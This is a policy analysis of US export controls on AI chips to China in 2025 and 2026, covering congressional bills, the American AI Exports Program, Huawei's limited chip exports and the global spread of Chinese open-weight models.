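Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that opponents of the bill repeated the main argument for the dependence strategy and added that the chips on offer were not the most advanced.

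Sacks objected that the bill would limit the president's freedom to act, and endorsed a post on X which argued that it would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China. If Mast's bill had been in force when the United States exchanged the H20 for magnets, the licences would have waited at least another 30 days, and members of Congress could have objected in public while the two governments were still bargaining. The Chinese side would also have had to consider whether Congress would block what the Americans had promised. Supporters of the bill consider the delay useful because it makes security controls harder to trade away.

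Issa made a more practical point, telling colleagues that "Congress is not a good regulator". He wanted the review at the beginning of the process because he worried that one at the end would hold up production. The problem is real, since a chipmaker has to reserve memory and factory capacity months ahead and could then lose the sale in the last 30 days. But Nvidia already ran that risk with the Chinese government, which held back H200s that BIS had approved.

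Mast replied that he would have no business interfering if the chips were for video games, but that "it is about the future of military warfare". He presented the bill as continuing Trump's limits on the best chips and said the administration had given technical help with the text. Huizenga alleged that some of the online critics were "literally being paid" for their opinions.

The parties disagreed about the sales despite the lopsided vote. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, supported Mast's bill but preferred an outright ban on H200 sales and had introduced a bill to impose one. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a statement that H200 sales to China endanger national security, but the committee rejected it along party lines. Republicans were willing to restrain the policy but not to condemn a decision that Trump had announced six weeks earlier, so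 it is doubtful that many would vote to block a particular licence by overriding his veto.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Supporters returned to the NDAA in 2026 with a broader package. Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that the Senate planned to add the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which restricts sales of chipmaking machines. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains would serve no one's interest.

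Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). In November, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by the columnist and former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt, called for a defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

By then, lawmakers and advocates thought the reports about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, had made Congress more likely to pass the measures, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, and members of Congress are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang told senators he believed it had not and said he had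 never given her confidential information, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. On 3 December 2026 he signalled support for the bills for the first time, according to Politico, as cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He then opened the hearing with Huang by saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut".

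Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, who draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes the terms:

- **Blackwell-class chips:** No sales to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- **Other advanced chips:** Congress gets 30 days to block a licence.
- **Cloud access:** New limits on Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, which Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania had supported.
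- **Location:** The Commerce Department must require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- **Chipmaking machines:** Allied governments get 150 days to match American restrictions, and companies such as ASML of the Netherlands need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

Negotiators had softened parts of the package. An earlier version would have banned the servicing outright, and in January Meeks had expected Mast's bill to keep Blackwell chips from China for at least two years. If Trump signs the package in December 2026 and the 18 months start when it takes effect, they will end in mid-2028. At Nvidia's current pace, Blackwell would by then be about two generations behind the company's newest chips, further behind than the H200 was when Trump approved it. A president could make the same case for selling Blackwell that officials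 made for the H200.

The ban would change little at first, since the White House already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China. But it would stop a president from trading them to Xi at a summit, as Trump seemed willing to consider in 2025. The limits on cloud access similarly overlap with BIS's rule of November 2026, but they would remain if BIS withdrew that rule, since only Congress could repeal the law.

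On the reported terms, H200 sales would remain legal. Their future depends partly on whether negotiators kept Mast's clauses ending existing licences and freezing new ones. If they did, Nvidia would need new licences for all the BIS-approved chips it has not yet shipped. Otherwise, the 30-day review would be the main new obstacle, and Trump could probably overcome it with a veto.

Congress had not published the final text by 4 December, although Bloomberg expected it within days, and neither chamber had voted on the compromise. Trump had apparently not said whether he would accept the chip measures. His administration fought the GAIN AI Act, and Sacks opposed Mast's bill in January, but officials also helped to draft parts of the package. The White House would probably find the review of H200 licences harder to accept than the Blackwell ban, since Bessent saw no need for further restrictions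 on older Nvidia chips.

Nvidia had stopped publicly fighting Congress. When Huang told senators that he could accept a role for Congress, Banks reminded him of Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?"

Trump could still veto the whole defence bill. He did so in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him within ten days. That vote showed that members will override him to pass the defence budget, including members who would hesitate to do so over a single chip licence.

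## Selling the American technology stack to other countries

While Congress was trying to limit chip sales to China, the Trump administration was trying to sell more American AI technology to other countries. Officials argued in 2025 that whoever supplies the world's AI infrastructure will set its standards, so the United States must compete with China for market share. Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports aimed to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", as quoted by CyberScoop. Defenders of chip sales to China often use the same argument, but the case for selling to China needs separate evidence from the case for selling to other countries.

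### How sales could set standards

Suppose Egypt builds a national data centre with Nvidia chips. Its engineers learn CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and universities teach it because employers want it. Ministries and companies write their software for CUDA. When the chips wear out, Nvidia's next chip is the easiest replacement because it runs the same software. If enough countries do the same, developers everywhere write for American chips first, and a country that buys from Huawei finds fewer programs and fewer trained engineers.

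American suppliers may also spread rules about privacy and security. The Washington Examiner opinion article *America has a plan to win the AI export race* gives the example of a health ministry that adopts American standards by default when it buys American diagnostic tools. According to the article, such a choice is nearly impossible to reverse once the infrastructure is in place.

Europe relies on American companies for most of its cloud computing, yet the European Union wrote its own privacy law and makes those companies obey it. Buyers also replace AI chips every few years, which gives them regular chances to switch suppliers, and moving their software to another company's chips is getting cheaper.

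A sale may not lead to lasting use. In its advice to the Commerce Department, the Institute for Progress warns that many governments don't know what they need AI for. It gives the example of a one-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled. It also says that most countries want American technology but don't want to depend on it. If an American company sells only the chips, a Chinese company can sell the cloud platform and applications that run on them.

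The institute prefers cloud services run by American companies, because a Chinese competitor would have to match the chips, platform and applications together. But a cautious government may refuse a service that an American company can cut off. The institute suggests putting the data centres in the customer's country and using confidential computing, which protects data while the chip processes it, but neither measure would stop the provider from closing the account.

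American companies were well ahead before their government began to help. According to the institute's figures for 2025, they provided more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States and operated more than a quarter of them.

### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the AI Action Plan

The Biden administration had tried to regulate AI chip sales worldwide with a single scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most other countries could each import about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027, or more if their government signed an agreement with Washington or an approved company ran the data centre. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the rule as an attempt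 to balance controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage for deals with individual countries.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The market-share argument also counts against the rule, since a country that cannot get enough American chips has a reason to try Huawei's. The same week, Trump visited the Gulf and announced AI deals there, and the administration began to negotiate with countries one at a time.

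A deal of 23 November 2026 shows how large these sales can be. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) puts the limit at 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. QAI, Qatar's national AI company, can have 100,000 of them, and the rest are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. If all the chips are B300s, they have the computing power of about 750,000 H200s, not far below the roughly 890,000 that the January 2026 rule allows for China. QAI's chips alone would then have five times the computing power of the Diffusion Rule's basic limit for a whole country. In return, Qatar accepts security requirements that include customer checks and limits on physical and remote access.

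The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, nine days after Nvidia announced that H20 sales to China would resume. The plan called on the Commerce and State departments to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for American allies, MeriTalk reports. But it also recommended denying adversaries advanced computing power, checking the location of exported chips and restricting more of the parts used in chipmaking machines.

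The plan therefore supports selling to allies and partners much more clearly than selling to China. Washington's security experts were unhappy with Trump's technology policy at the time, but *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) attributes their anger to the H20 decision.

### The American AI Exports Program

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program for promoting full-stack packages abroad. The department launched the American AI Exports Program on the deadline, 21 October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. It did not open applications until April 2026.

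Each package comes from a consortium of companies and must cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications. The program's rules, in the Federal Register (2026), exclude members, subcontractors and local partners from China and other "countries of concern", as well as open-weight models developed by Chinese companies. American content should make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value. Packages built around Nvidia's chips could fall short of that share, because the rules count value from manufacturing in the United States and TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan.

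The rules make some allowance for governments that want an AI industry of their own. A foreign company can be the main hardware supplier or provide the models in a package for its home country, if the commerce secretary decides this serves American interests.

Companies had submitted 78 applications to the American AI Exports program when the window closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). That was three times as many as the Commerce Department had expected, and officials worried that they had too few staff for their growing work abroad, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

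Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, about two months later than the schedule in its rules implied. By then it was calling the program "American SI Exports", after "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. The consortia have only 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM, because several companies lead more than one, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

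Exporters whose packages are selected get faster licence reviews, help from American officials and priority referrals for federal financing, but they still have to win contracts. American diplomats will offer foreign buyers a "menu" of packages, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). No export contract under the program was publicly known by early December 2026. Commerce planned to open a second round on 30 November for companies pursuing a single foreign deal. These companies need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. This round may produce contracts sooner because each application starts with a specific deal.

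The government has little money for steering exports compared with what the industry invests. The Institute for Progress counts about $305 billion over six years from the two federal agencies most likely to finance the packages, and that money also has to cover energy, transport and other projects. The institute expects the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

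In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the program to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. CNAS (2025) similarly wanted to concentrate resources on "swing markets", where companies may invest less than American strategic interests require. The Institute for Progress suggests Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and advises against subsidising sales to the European Union or the Gulf, where American companies are already strong.

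On the day Commerce named the consortia, however, BIS made two of those three markets harder to supply. It announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because Lutnick had determined that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, Johnson reports. Companies with sales already under way got 90 days to obtain the licences. Faster reviews may shorten the delay for the selected packages, but the requirements give Brazilian buyers another reason to consider Huawei.

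### Why sales to China are a separate question

A supporter of denial can favour exports to the rest of the world without contradiction. Moolenaar's July 2025 letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP opposed H20 sales but agreed with the administration that American companies should build the world's AI infrastructure. The think tank FDD (2025) supported the exports program as a way to limit China's share of the global market. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* predicts that American standards will spread with American technology, but also calls for strict rules to stop adversaries from getting chips and cloud computing.

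Dependence on American chips is more likely to last in most other countries than in China, where the government is building a domestic industry and restricts American chips to protect it. Brazil and Qatar may want a second supplier, but neither has a chipmaker like Huawei, so both will probably keep importing chips. Computing power in Brazil or Qatar also doesn't strengthen America's main rival, as long as the chips stay there and Chinese companies don't rent them.

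Supporters of sales to China reply that the Chinese market affects all the others, because models that Chinese developers build in CUDA run best on American chips. The spread of Chinese models abroad tests that claim. Supporters also expect competition in China to weaken Huawei in other countries, which matters only if Huawei has chips to export.

### Huawei's AI chips outside China

Huawei seems to have exported very few AI chips by late 2026. There is no reliable public count, but the known plans are small or tentative. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office retracted the remark the next day. A year later, Huawei was still only considering Ascend deployments in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). In September 2026, it was exploring Malaysia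 and Egypt, according to The Straits Times (*Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026).

Days later, Huawei shelved its global AI chip rollout because it could not meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

Huawei has since turned to renting out computing power. In November it and several Chinese partners opened a cluster of Ascend 950DT chips for foreign customers on China's southern coast for 1 billion yuan ($150 million), according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At Huawei's quoted price of more than 250,000 yuan per chip, the whole budget would buy fewer than 4,000 chips, little more than 1 percent of the number Qatar may import. On 30 November Huawei also opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to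 overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

Huawei can earn money abroad without shipping chips by renting out computing power from data centres in China, and it can give that capacity back to Chinese customers when they need it. But many governments require companies to keep sensitive data inside the country, so foreign customers can't use a data centre in China for some of the most valuable work.

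Huawei's shortage also undermines the idea that selling to China protects American markets elsewhere. If Chinese companies could buy large numbers of H200s, they would need fewer Ascends, and Huawei would have more chips to sell in Brazil or Egypt. Nvidia's sales to China in 2026 were too small to free up many Ascends. Sales of a million H200s might have, unless Beijing had made companies buy Chinese chips alongside them.

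Chinese competition could grow quickly in small markets. A small country may want only a few hundred chips, which Huawei could spare even now. The Institute for Progress expects Chinese companies to compete by bundling small numbers of chips with other technology, and Huawei has long sold telecoms equipment in developing countries. Its next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027. American exporters therefore have reason to move quickly in small markets, but much less reason to fear losing an order as large as Qatar's.

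### Whether sales to China use other countries' supply

The January 2026 rule protects only American customers from losing chips to Chinese buyers, and Huang's promise to put America first also covers only them. A sale to China may therefore delay an order from Brazil or Qatar.

Selling chips to China would probably reduce other countries' supply only modestly. If processor dies were the scarce part, a million H200s for China would displace 500,000 B300s. Partner countries would lose about 125,000 of those, or about 7 percent of the chips the Institute for Progress forecast they would get in 2026. The 80,000 or so chips that Nvidia sold to China in its best quarter would have reduced their supply by only about 10,000.

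Chips that Nvidia makes for China but cannot deliver are a larger waste. The 600,000 H200s reportedly held up in Hong Kong contain as many dies as 300,000 B300s, enough to fill Qatar's allowance through 2028. Nvidia could offer the H200s to other countries, but it might have to cut the price because those buyers can order Blackwells.

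## Chinese open-weight models as a test of the stack strategy

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that models built on American chips will spread the use of those chips to other countries. Chinese models have spread widely since 2025, which makes it possible to test the argument. The best known are Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi. Most are open-weight, so a company in any country can download them and run them on the chips it chooses.

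### Success at one layer and loss at another

Suppose a bank in Brazil wants a model to answer customers' questions. It can combine American and Chinese products in several ways:

| What the bank uses | Chips | Cloud | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model in an American cloud | American | American | American |
| Qwen on Nvidia chips rented from Amazon | American | American | Chinese |
| DeepSeek's own online service | American or Chinese | Chinese | Chinese |
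| Qwen on Ascend chips rented from Huawei | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese |

If the bank runs Qwen on Nvidia chips, American companies win the chip and cloud business but lose the model business. Whether that is a good outcome for the United States depends on which layer matters more.

The first argument for chips is financial. Qwen is free to download, so the bank pays mainly for computing power, and some of that payment reaches Nvidia. The bank can also replace Qwen with another open model fairly easily, while switching to Huawei's chips means finding a supplier and adapting the bank's software. China also gains little leverage from a model the bank has already downloaded, because nobody can take it back.

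The case for including models in the stack strategy is that developers decide which questions their models refuse and how the models describe subjects such as Taiwan. A bank that chooses Qwen also pays nothing to OpenAI or Anthropic, which would have spent some of the money on research. Free models can also bring in customers for other Chinese products. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba offers Qwen through its cloud service in Southeast Asia and Africa. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models, and better models attract more users.

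The Trump administration's export programme counts the model layer too, since it excludes Chinese open-weight models from its packages.

### Downloads and derivative models

Most developers publish their open models on Hugging Face, an American website that counts downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads.

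Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are models made by training an existing model further. They used a label on each derivative's page to identify its parent model, and excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads. The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026. Derivatives are better evidence of real use than downloads, because making one takes some work.

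Download counts can be a poor measure of how much a model is used. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a model each night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads the model once and serves a million customers adds one.

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Many models of this size can run on a laptop, so their downloads are a poor measure of demand for data-centre chips.

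Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal records to reduce noise in the download counts. They counted at most one download per user per day. They also counted only downloads in the year after a model's creation, because old models get many automatic downloads from software that never uses them. By this measure, China led narrowly among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 17.1 percent of downloads to 15.8 percent for the United States.

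More than half of the downloads in that comparison went to models from unaffiliated people and international groups. Many of these models were modified or compressed copies of models from large companies. The Decoder published another breakdown of the project's data for 2025, which puts China at 44.2 percent and the United States at 27.9 percent. It probably counts copies toward the country of the original model and includes more repeated downloads. China leads in both breakdowns, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the method.

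The gap has since grown. From the start of 2026 to mid-August, Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) from CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. Alibaba's more widely quoted figure of 3 billion also covers other websites, including ModelScope in China. Rai describes that figure as a six-month total, but CCPIT describes it as cumulative.

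These counts exclude closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which users cannot download. The counts therefore show which open models developers prefer, but not how much of the world's AI use relies on Chinese models.

### Token shares on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is an American service that passes users' requests to hundreds of open and closed models. By August 2026, Chinese models handled more than 60 percent of its traffic, which exceeded 20 trillion tokens a week, according to Fortune (2026). A year earlier, American models handled about 70 percent.

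American companies made a similar switch. Chinese models' share of the tokens these companies processed on OpenRouter rose from 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025 (CNBC figures cited by Park, 2026) to a record 58 percent by mid-July 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Fortune (2026) also reports that Cursor, an American start-up, used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi its "lower-level work".

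But OpenRouter's customers are unusual. A company that uses only OpenAI's models can buy them directly, while one that compares prices across many models has a reason to use OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter's data because it is skewed towards models that are hard to get elsewhere. The service is also small. Google reported in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, about 15 times OpenRouter's rate the following August.

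Tokens are also a poor measure of spending. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) notes that some companies' tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much as others'. If Chinese models process 60 percent of tokens and American models 40 percent, but American tokens cost 10 times as much, American companies still receive 87 percent of the spending. At 30 times the price, they receive 95 percent.

Chinese models' share of usage looks larger when only open models are counted. In January 2026, they processed 72.7 percent of the tokens handled by OpenRouter's ten most popular open models, according to Lambert and Brand. When OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz included closed models in a 2025 study, the share of Chinese open models peaked at nearly 30 percent, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025).

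### DeepSeek's share by country

The best comparison between countries covers only DeepSeek. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) uses anonymous usage data from its products, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. It estimates DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025 at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, and low in North America and Europe.

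American services are restricted or hard to get in Russia, Cuba and Belarus, so DeepSeek did not win most of these users from American companies. Competition is more open in Africa, where DeepSeek's chatbot is free and needs no credit card, and where Huawei has helped to promote it. An Associated Press story carried by ClickOrlando (2026) reported that DeepSeek's share was higher in many countries where it was the default chatbot on Chinese phones.

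Microsoft's estimates give little information about private use by companies. If a Kenyan insurer builds an assistant on Qwen, its customers may never know which model they are using.

Chatbot users also matter less to the chip argument than companies that run their own models. When someone in Nairobi uses DeepSeek's app, DeepSeek chooses the computers that handle the request, so Nvidia gains only if those computers use its chips.

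### The chips that developers used for training

DeepSeek built V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on Nvidia hardware. The House Select Committee on the CCP argued in a July 2025 letter that H20s directly enabled R1, a reasoning model. Huawei confirmed that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for part of the training of V4 Flash, the smaller version of V4, according to Reuters reporting in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek did not disclose whether it also used Nvidia chips.

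Moonshot trained Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on Nvidia chips that included Blackwells, according to three people cited by OODA Loop. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, said the training took place in a Thai data centre, where American rules might have allowed it. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to the US government, Moonshot also bought Blackwell systems. The Next Web reports that Moonshot has a separate arrangement with Alibaba for 20,000 Hopper chips, whose location is unclear.

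The main exception among the large models is LongCat-2.0, which Meituan trained entirely on Chinese chips. The consultant Paul Triolo told Fortune (2026) that this "would have been inconceivable in October 2022", when the first American controls took effect.

Developers therefore still trained these models largely on American chips, but licensed exports do not explain how Moonshot trained Kimi K3. Washington has never licensed Blackwells for China, so Moonshot must have used foreign data centres, smuggled chips or both.

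### The chips that run Chinese models abroad

Nobody publishes a count of the chips that run Chinese models outside China. They are probably mostly American, because a company that hosts an open model usually rents chips from a cloud provider, and Huawei has exported very few. For example, CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented Nvidia H200s and B200s.

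Popular Chinese models give Nvidia's customers a reason to buy newer chips, and Nvidia promotes its hardware for running them. It published a version of Kimi K3 that it had tested on eight of its top Blackwell chips, according to the model's page on Nvidia's website. In December 2025, ARY News' *Nvidia servers speed up AI models from China's Moonshoot AI and others* (2025) reported that Nvidia was advertising that its newest server ran an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, ten times as fast as the previous generation did.

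V4 is the clearest case of a developer preparing a release for Chinese chips. Huawei worked closely with DeepSeek before the launch, according to the South China Morning Post. Huawei and its rival Cambricon supported V4 on the day it came out. Previously, only Nvidia had supported new models on the day of release, and other chips typically took months, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

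However, DeepSeek did not abandon Nvidia. It used both Nvidia and Huawei hardware to check V4's method of spreading work across chips, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026).

Some foreign users may already depend on Huawei's Ascend chips without knowing it. DeepSeek serves part of its traffic from these chips, and its published figures do not separate Chinese and foreign customers.

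### What each strategy predicts

Huang gives the simplest version of the dependence reading. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, investors sold Nvidia's shares because they feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Huang disagreed, telling Axios that "free AI should be great for chips" because cheap models bring in new users who need computing power (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026).

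Moolenaar drew the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In a letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP, he argued that Washington must ensure "the world does not adopt Chinese AI models trained on U.S. technology". He expected large H20 sales to help Chinese companies build powerful models and give them away to win market share and set the global standard.

| Strategy | Prediction | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
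|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Companies outside China run Chinese models mainly on American chips | Probably true, since Huawei has exported few chips |
| Dependence | Cheap Chinese models raise demand for American chips | Nvidia's sales grew rapidly, but mainly because of American spending |
| Dependence | Developers who cannot buy American chips stop tuning models for them | DeepSeek added support for Huawei and kept support for Nvidia |
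| Denial | Leading Chinese models need American chips for training | True of R1 and apparently of Kimi K3, but not of LongCat-2.0 |
| Denial | These models take users from American ones | True on OpenRouter, much less clear in total spending |
| Denial | Withholding chips slows the models' spread | Downloads grew twelvefold in a year when Nvidia sold China few chips |

Huang is probably right that Chinese models spread American chips abroad, but this is a weak argument for selling chips to China. Whether or not Washington lets it buy H200s, a Chinese developer that wants customers in Brazil or the United States has to support the chips those customers already use, which are mostly Nvidia's. The argument would be stronger if Huawei began to export chips in large numbers, because developers could then reach foreign customers without Nvidia.

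Moolenaar was right about the competition, but the models spread without the chip sales he opposed, which is a problem for his argument. Total downloads of Chinese models rose from 97 million in March 2025 to 1.15 billion in March 2026, according to Lambert and Brand, and for nearly all of that year Nvidia sold China almost no H20s or H200s. Developers had older chips, and some rented or smuggled newer ones. A supporter of denial can fairly reply that this shows the controls had gaps.

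Open weights also make denial less effective, because China's chip shortage limits how many customers Moonshot can serve itself but not how many companies abroad can run Kimi on their own chips. Denial can therefore slow the spread of Chinese open models only by hindering training and research, which makes the models worse or delays their release.

The shortage may have made Chinese models more attractive. Fortune quoted Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, as saying that the lack of computing power "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency". Efficient models are cheap to run, and low prices attract many of their users. But Moonshot is seeking more Blackwells for its next model, so it evidently expects to do better with more chips.

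### How far behind the Chinese models are

The US government's tests suggest that American companies still lead where quality matters most. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models only two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. On one private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

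Kimi K3 also performed well below the newest American models on preliminary hacking tests, according to a joint British and American assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

CAISI's price comparison shows a smaller advantage for DeepSeek than the usual comparisons do. Park contrasts DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.14 per million input tokens, with GPT-5.5, at $5.00, but GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model. CAISI instead compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and measured the cost of tasks that both could solve. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its costs ranged from 53 percent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent above. American companies could therefore compete for much of the cheaper work that DoorDash and others now give to Chinese models.

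### The American response

American companies have begun to release more open models. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the ATOM report, started the ATOM Project in 2025 to press for American investment in open models, as he explains in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*. Total downloads are still lopsided. Between August 2025 and late March 2026, Nvidia's open models had 30.7 million downloads and those of the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, had 14.8 million.

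OpenAI has done better with its gpt-oss models. Lambert and Brand found that the larger one had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, while no other model with 100 to 250 billion parameters had more than 6.1 million. Developers will evidently choose an American open model when a good one exists. Meta and Nvidia released new ones in the summer of 2026, according to Rai. Such a model helps Nvidia at both the model and chip layers, since it can replace Qwen and still run on Nvidia's chips.

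The US government has also considered restricting the Chinese models. Bessent said in July 2026 that the administration could sanction foreign developers that stole from American companies, Axios reports. He was referring to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts to distill Claude. Kratsios made a similar accusation against Moonshot but gave no evidence, according to The Next Web.

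Twenty-five companies signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. The letter urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", defends distillation as a common technique, and asks the government to pursue unlawful copying through narrower rules. It came four days after reports that the administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell closed models and would gain most from a ban, did not sign.

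A U.S. ban on Chinese models would probably cost Nvidia little revenue at home, because American companies could run other models on the same chips. It would help American developers win back U.S. customers, but companies abroad, such as a bank in Brazil, could go on using Qwen.
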